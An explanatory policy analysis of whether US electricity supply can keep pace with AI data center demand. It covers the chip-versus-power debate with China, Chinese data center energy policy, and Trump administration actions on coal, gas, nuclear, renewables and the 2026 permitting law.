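Epoch AI's researchers argued in a December 2025 newsletter, "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", that companies can overcome the problem. In July 2026, Ostrovsky asked whether American supply would keep up and answered "Probably". His main reason is that energy is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can afford to pay extra for power.

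A rough calculation supports him. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Powering all of it for a year at the 10.8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Senator Heinrich said he paid would cost about $28 billion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because the $1 trillion is for future capacity and the $28 billion is for capacity that already exists. But the industry could afford electricity even at twice the price.

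Companies can also pay to get power sooner. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. If one site cannot get enough power, companies could link several. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run spread over about a dozen sites. That would be enough for many of the largest runs it expects in 2030, which it estimates will need 4 to 16 GW.

These solutions can harm people outside the companies. Nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and the regional market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky also expects supply to respond to demand partly because prices were flat for two decades, but demand hardly grew in that time, so the flat prices are weak evidence of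 how the grid will cope with a boom.

Power shortages have delayed some projects and made them more expensive, but they have not stopped the AI data center industry from growing very fast. The amount of power that the computers in the largest AI data center can draw has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. However, OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 GW running in April 2026 out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

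### Chips

The United States had several times China's AI computing power in 2025, with less than half as much electricity. If electricity decided the race, China should already have had most of the world's AI computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a 2025 forecast, put China's share at about 15%.

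This is mostly because American companies design the leading AI chips, and the US government restricts their export to China. Some chips reach China anyway, and the AI Futures Project assumed that enforcement would stay poor. It also assumed that China would pool two-thirds of its computing power in one national project, while American companies went on competing with each other. Even with these assumptions, which favor China, it forecast that the leading American company would have 15–20% of the world's computing power and the Chinese project 10%.

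Chips remain scarce for American companies too. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* judged that the industry could overcome limits on chip production, but in November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as exceeding supply. When chips are scarce everywhere, a delay at one site sets the country back less, because the owner can often install the chips at another site that already has power.

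More electricity can partly make up for worse chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so chips two years behind the best need roughly twice the power for the same work. China can supply that extra power more easily than most countries, but it would also need someone to manufacture many more of the older chips.

The importance of electricity therefore depends on the chip supply. If Washington loosened its controls, or Chinese manufacturers caught up, China could turn its spare power into computing much faster than it can now, and Burgum's warning would be more convincing. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because grid and permitting limits are tightening in the United States while China mobilizes to close the gap.

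The claim that electricity will decide the race also implies that the race has an end. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that it has no clear finish line, and points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. If so, a power shortage could reduce the US lead for a while without permanently deciding the competition.

### China's policy on power for AI

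Chinese state media also link electricity to AI. Andrey Pochelyntsev's November 2026 article in the state-run Beijing Review has a section headed "No power, no AI." He says that even the most advanced chips are useless without a reliable power supply, much as Wright said of American talent and companies. But he treats this as a coordination problem, in which the government has to plan data centers, power plants and the grid together.

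His example is the Eastern Data, Western Computing program, which the Chinese government outlined in 2021. Most users of digital services live in eastern China, but land and energy are cheaper in the west, where building and running a data center costs 50–70% of what it does in the east. The government therefore steers work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training models and storing data, to western hubs, while services that have to respond instantly stay near their users.

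In July 2025 China's main planning agency also required new data centers in the national hubs to get 80% of their electricity from clean sources, Schonhardt and Hiar reported. But coal still supplies about 70% of the electricity used by all Chinese data centers, according to the IEA, and Pochelyntsev concedes that the centers are being built too fast to run entirely on clean power.

American officials can fairly point to that 70% as proof that coal powers Chinese AI today. But the 80% rule weakens their argument that competing with China means burning more coal, because it requires China's newest data centers to rely mainly on other sources. China can take that risk partly because it has many underused coal plants to fall back on when the wind drops.

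## How the argument was used for coal, gas and nuclear power

The administration used the need for more electricity mainly to promote coal, gas and nuclear power, although that need doesn't favor any particular fuel. Its powers over the three differed greatly. Wright could order an old coal plant to keep running but could not order anyone to build a gas plant, and even a fast-tracked reactor takes years to deliver electricity.

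### Coal

Burgum applied the argument to coal within a month of the Council's creation. At CERAWeek in March 2025, he told Bloomberg News that under the national energy emergency, which Trump had declared on his first day in office, "we've got to keep every plant open". He also wanted owners to restart units they had shut, and said this would help meet demand from AI, according to Reuters' *Interior Secretary Doug Burgum* (2025). Coal supplied more than half of American electricity at the start of the century and less than a fifth by the time he spoke.

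On April 8, 2025, Trump signed several measures to support coal. Executive Order 14261 described coal as critical to meeting demand from new factories and AI data centers, and directed three departments to find regions where coal plants could power such centers. It also directed Burgum, as the Council's chair, to designate coal a "mineral", so that mines could get federal help meant for mineral production. Executive Order 14262 required Wright to identify regions short of reserve capacity and to use his emergency powers to keep important plants there from closing. A separate proclamation gave some coal plants a two-year exemption from stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollution.

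The Energy Department published the resulting grid reliability report on July 7, 2025. In it, the department warned that failing to power the data centers needed for the AI arms race could leave adversary nations in control of digital infrastructure. It modeled a 2030 scenario in which 104 GW of plants had closed and new data centers drew 50 GW. It estimated that hours of power shortage would then rise from about 8 a year to more than 800.

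That estimate is probably too high. The model included closures and demand growth through 2030 but counted only new plants that were already at an advanced stage, although developers can plan and finish a solar farm or a battery in that time. The report also supports Burgum's policy less than its headline figure suggests, because the modelled hours of shortage rose more than thirtyfold even with no closures. If the department was right about demand, keeping every old plant open would leave most of the problem unsolved, and the country would need a great deal of new supply.

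Wright's emergency power comes from section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. If he finds that a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or a similar cause has created an emergency, he can order a plant to run. The plant's owner can recover its costs at rates that federal regulators approve. An order that conflicts with environmental rules expires after 90 days, but he can renew it. Earlier secretaries mostly used the power for a few days at a time, during storms and heat waves, when a utility or grid operator asked for help.

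Wright used the argument to stop planned closures. On May 23, 2025, eight days before Consumers Energy was due to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, he ordered the company to keep it available because the Midwest might run short of power that summer. The company had not asked for the order and had already bought a gas plant as a replacement. Wright renewed the order in August and November.

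Consumers Energy told investors that by the end of September, running Campbell had cost it $80 million more than the plant earned, or roughly $600,000 a day. Regulators let the company recover the money from customers across the northern and central Midwest. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the orders in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that a closure planned years in advance is not an emergency. This is the main legal weakness of using section 202(c) this way, because a forecast of AI demand in 2030 is hard to call an emergency in 2025, even if it may justify building plants.

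In December 2025 Wright issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit, Craig 1, had broken down earlier that month, so its owners would have had to repair it before it could generate electricity.

These orders preserved capacity that might help on a very cold evening, but they added no new capacity. Companies also showed little interest in new coal. In October 2025 the Interior Department auctioned 167 million tons of federal coal in Montana, whose mines Senator Daines had brought up at Burgum's confirmation hearing. The only bidder offered $186,000, about a tenth of a cent per ton, and the department rejected it.

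### Gas

The case for gas as the fuel of the AI boom is stronger than the case for coal, because data center companies are ordering gas plants themselves. Webb and Plautz reported that Wright presented gas at CERAWeek as an obvious way to power AI. He also acknowledged a conflict within energy dominance, since the administration wanted to export much more liquefied gas while burning more gas at home, which could raise prices for Americans. He called higher prices unacceptable and said that more drilling and pipelines would prevent them.

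The Council's most direct intervention concerned PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator. On January 16, 2026, Burgum and Wright announced an agreement with a bipartisan group of governors to advance more than $15 billion of new power plants. Technology companies, which the announcement did not name, would pay for the plants rather than taxpayers. Burgum said the plants would "usher in the age of artificial intelligence", but the Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) quotes nobody mentioning China. The department described the plants as baseload. At $2,000 per kilowatt, a recent estimate for an efficient gas plant, $15 billion would buy about 7.5 GW.

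In the agreement, the White House and the governors called on PJM, which runs the region's power auctions, to hold a special auction offering new plants 15-year contracts, but nobody was committed to build one. PJM would charge the cost to data centers that had not arranged their own supply. Long contracts make it easier for developers to borrow, but the payments will still be due if the AI boom fades after a few years. Other customers are protected only if the data center companies remain bound to make those payments. Peter Lake's complaint in July about PJM's "continued failure" suggests that the White House was unhappy with what followed.

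Outside PJM, companies were rapidly proposing new gas plants. The United States had 378 GW of gas capacity in development by the middle of 2026, up from 252 GW at the start of the year, according to Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026). Half of it, 189 GW, would directly power data centers. The total includes plants that had only been announced, and only 52 GW was under construction, though that was still about twice the 24 GW that China was building.

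Many of the other projects will never be built. Historically, about 30% of proposed American gas projects have reached commercial operation, according to Michael Thomas, founder of the market research company Cleanview, quoted in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*. At that rate, about 113 GW of the 378 GW would be built. Spread over ten years, that is only slightly more per year than the country added on average from 2005 to 2024. Thomas expects a lower rate this time, 20–25%, because so many of the plants depend on data centers that may not be built.

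Other counts are more conservative. Rives and Dlin (2026) reported S&P Global Market Intelligence data showing 156.9 GW of fossil-fuel plants planned or in early construction, nearly all of them gas. That total grew by just 1% in the second quarter of 2026, after two years of double-digit quarterly growth. One slow quarter is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but local opposition to data centers was spreading, and in July New York became the first state to halt construction of large ones, for up to a year.

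The most immediate obstacle is a shortage of gas turbines. A gas turbine burns fuel to spin a shaft that drives a generator, and an efficient "combined-cycle" plant uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Three companies dominate the market for large turbines, and Martos found that all three had growing backlogs and delivery times of several years. American orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Orders were 66 GW in 2000 but never exceeded 11 GW in later years, up to 2023. After that slump, manufacturers have good reason to hesitate before building factories to meet the current demand.

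The shortage has made gas plants expensive. John Ketchum of NextEra Energy said at CERAWeek that a plant his company opened in Florida in 2022 had cost $785 per kilowatt and would now cost $2,400. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* that American investment in gas power tripled in 2025, and that the IEA expected the country to spend more than China on fossil-fuel power plants in 2026. Some of that money covered higher turbine prices, so spending is a poor guide to how much capacity companies are adding.

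Data center developers are avoiding the queue by ordering piston engines and smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines. The engine capacity planned for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW, according to Martos. These machines can be delivered much sooner, but they burn more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity, so they cost more to run and emit more carbon dioxide.

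S&P Global's analysts expect companies to add about 80 GW of gas capacity by 2030. That is more than the 50 GW that Anthropic said American AI would need by 2028, although other customers will want some of it. Gas is therefore the fuel where the officials' argument best matches what AI companies are doing. But the companies had their own reasons to buy gas, and neither the Council nor a permit can shorten the wait for a turbine.

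### Nuclear power

On May 7, 2025, a congressman asked Wright how his department would help the country compete in the AI race. Wright replied that the government had to "get out of the way" of private investment and that nuclear energy was "perfectly positioned" to meet the demand, according to Nuclear News' *DOE's Wright appears before House subcommittee* (2025). At the same hearing, he defended the administration's plan to cut his department's Office of Nuclear Energy, saying the cuts did not reflect a lack of interest and promising to bring in private capital.

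Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on May 23. Their long-term aim was to quadruple American nuclear capacity, from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050. They also set nearer targets:

- At least three test reactors were to reach criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.
- The Energy Department was to have an advanced reactor running at one of its sites within 30 months, with AI computing among its intended customers.
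- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.
- By 2030, the industry was to have ten large new reactors under construction and to get 5 GW more from existing ones.

The order on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed AI among the energy-intensive industries that reactors could power. According to another order, two foreign countries, a reference to Russia and China, had designed 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017. That concern was about who sells reactors rather than who leads in AI.

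Wright met the July 4 target with one more reactor than it required. His department chose 11 projects in August 2025 and authorized them itself, without the usual Nuclear Regulatory Commission license. Valar Atomics' Ward 250 was the second to reach criticality (World Nuclear News, *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program*, 2026), and a third had followed by July 1 (Patteson, *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline*, 2026). Aalo Atomics started the fourth in Idaho early on July 4 (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). Oklo, on whose board Wright once sat, missed the date but announced criticality by early August (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026).

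Getting four new designs to that point within a year is impressive by the standards of the American nuclear industry, but it added nothing to the electricity supply. The Department of Energy (2026) described Aalo's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, and Valar's was one too. Such a test shows that the physics of the core works, because the chain reaction sustains itself, but it produces almost no heat. The company still has to show that the reactor can run hot for years and generate power at a price customers will pay. It will normally also need a license from the commission to sell electricity commercially.

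Large reactors would add far more power, but later. The administration plans to lend $17.5 billion to support the development of ten of them, according to Patteson. The last two large reactors that American companies finished, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion together, so the loans would pay for roughly one reactor at that price. Even if companies meet the 2030 target, the ten reactors will still be under construction that year, when Epoch AI projects that American AI could need 100 GW.

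Burgum makes a better case for small modular reactors. He told a security conference in Bahrain in November 2025 that companies could put them next to customers and save the cost of transmission lines (IISS's *National Security and Energy* (2025)). That would make it easier to get power to a particular site. He also credited Trump's orders with attracting record investment. But more than a dozen companies were still developing designs, and gas engines can already be placed next to customers.

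### The dispute over wind and solar

While it promoted these fuels, the administration was obstructing wind and solar power, which developers could build fastest. In July 2025 the Interior Department required Burgum's office to review nearly every decision on wind and solar projects that needed the department's approval. By September the administration had halted construction of nearly finished offshore wind farms and canceled a $4.9 billion loan guarantee for a grid upgrade, according to Schonhardt and Hiar. A federal judge let work resume on one of the wind farms, Revolution Wind off Rhode Island, later that month.

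Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton professor who models energy systems, told Schonhardt and Hiar that the administration had gone beyond ranking energy above climate change and was "actively blocking" cheap projects that were ready to build. He considered this the biggest threat to America's ability to shape the future of AI. Aaron Bartnick, the former Biden official who had argued for more of every source, said the country would do better to follow Burgum's own policies as governor of North Dakota, which gets a large share of its electricity from wind.

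Ketchum's figures support them on speed. He told CERAWeek that the country had built 175 GW of renewables in the previous five years and only 13 GW of gas, and that a new gas plant took about five years to bring online. The new renewables also generate more electricity in total, although wind and solar plants produce less per gigawatt. Even if all 175 GW were solar, which usually produces less than wind, it would generate about 385 TWh a year, compared with 114 TWh from the gas plants if they always ran at full power. Ketchum had a commercial interest in saying this, but the EIA likewise reported that wind, solar and batteries made up more than 80% of the capacity the country added in 2024.

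The size of the loss is less certain. Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, counted nearly 14 GW of projects canceled or delayed in the first months of 2025, but some of the delayed projects will still go ahead, and developers cancel projects for many reasons. Construction has continued despite the administration's policies. In August 2026 S&P Global's analysts said that solar, wind and batteries dominated the more than 90 GW then under construction. But the IEA has lowered its forecast for new American wind and solar power, partly because Congress and Trump are phasing out the tax credits.

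When Schonhardt and Hiar asked why the administration was canceling clean energy projects if it needed power to win the AI race, the Interior Department's spokesperson did not explain, saying only that Burgum would keep stressing the importance of "reliable, affordable power". Agen did give a reason at CSIS, where he said that taxpayers should not support intermittent sources.

Both points have some force. Data center developers want power around the clock, and Webb and Plautz reported that this could rule out relying on wind and solar without batteries or backup plants. But the need for backup is a reason to build gas plants and batteries as well, not to stop a wind farm that would save fuel whenever the wind blew. An objection to subsidies is a reason to end the tax credits, but it does not justify refusing a permit to a company willing to build without them.

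### The permitting law

The permitting bill that Agen had called a top priority is now law. Four senators, two from each party, unveiled the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on September 30, 2026, and the Senate passed it on November 19, according to Treisman (2026) in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*. The vote was 62–33 in the Senate and 249–176 in the House, which passed the bill on December 1. Most Democrats in both chambers opposed it. Trump signed it at the Interior Department on December 3.

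BAAJA limits the length and scope of environmental reviews. It also cuts the deadline for opponents to sue from five years to 150 days, and only people who took part in the formal comment process can sue (Inquisitr, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*, 2026). New data centers must either plan to pay for the generation and transmission they need or build their own power sources. The law also gives the federal government more authority to approve large power lines and protects permits that agencies have already issued (Geman, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, 2026).

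The protection for permits matters most to renewable developers, since the administration had halted wind farms that already had permits. Jason Grumet, who heads their trade group, the American Clean Power Association, expected permitting for a major project to take two or three years instead of the current six to eight. Oil and gas companies also supported the bill, because it makes pipelines harder to block in court. Coal has less to gain, because Wright's emergency orders keep existing plants open and those plants don't need the new approvals that BAAJA speeds up. Environmental groups lose time and grounds to sue, and Native American tribes have a smaller role in historic preservation reviews.

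Trump presented the American Affordability and Jobs Act as a way to compete with China, according to Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026), but he compared the two countries on construction, saying China had opened 11 nuclear plants in four years and the United States one. He and his aides also said the law would let companies build more data centers. Most of the White House's case for the law, like its name, was about jobs and the cost of living. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) led with faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs.

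How much the law helps wind and solar will depend on the officials who have been obstructing them. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, who helped write it, wanted it to produce more renewable energy, a goal Trump has not been keen to support (Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). The day before the signing, Wright said the law would make renewables easier to build. When reporters asked Agen how the administration would treat renewables, he said it was "going to follow the language that's in the law". House Democratic leaders had opposed the bill partly because it does not guarantee that low-carbon projects will go ahead.
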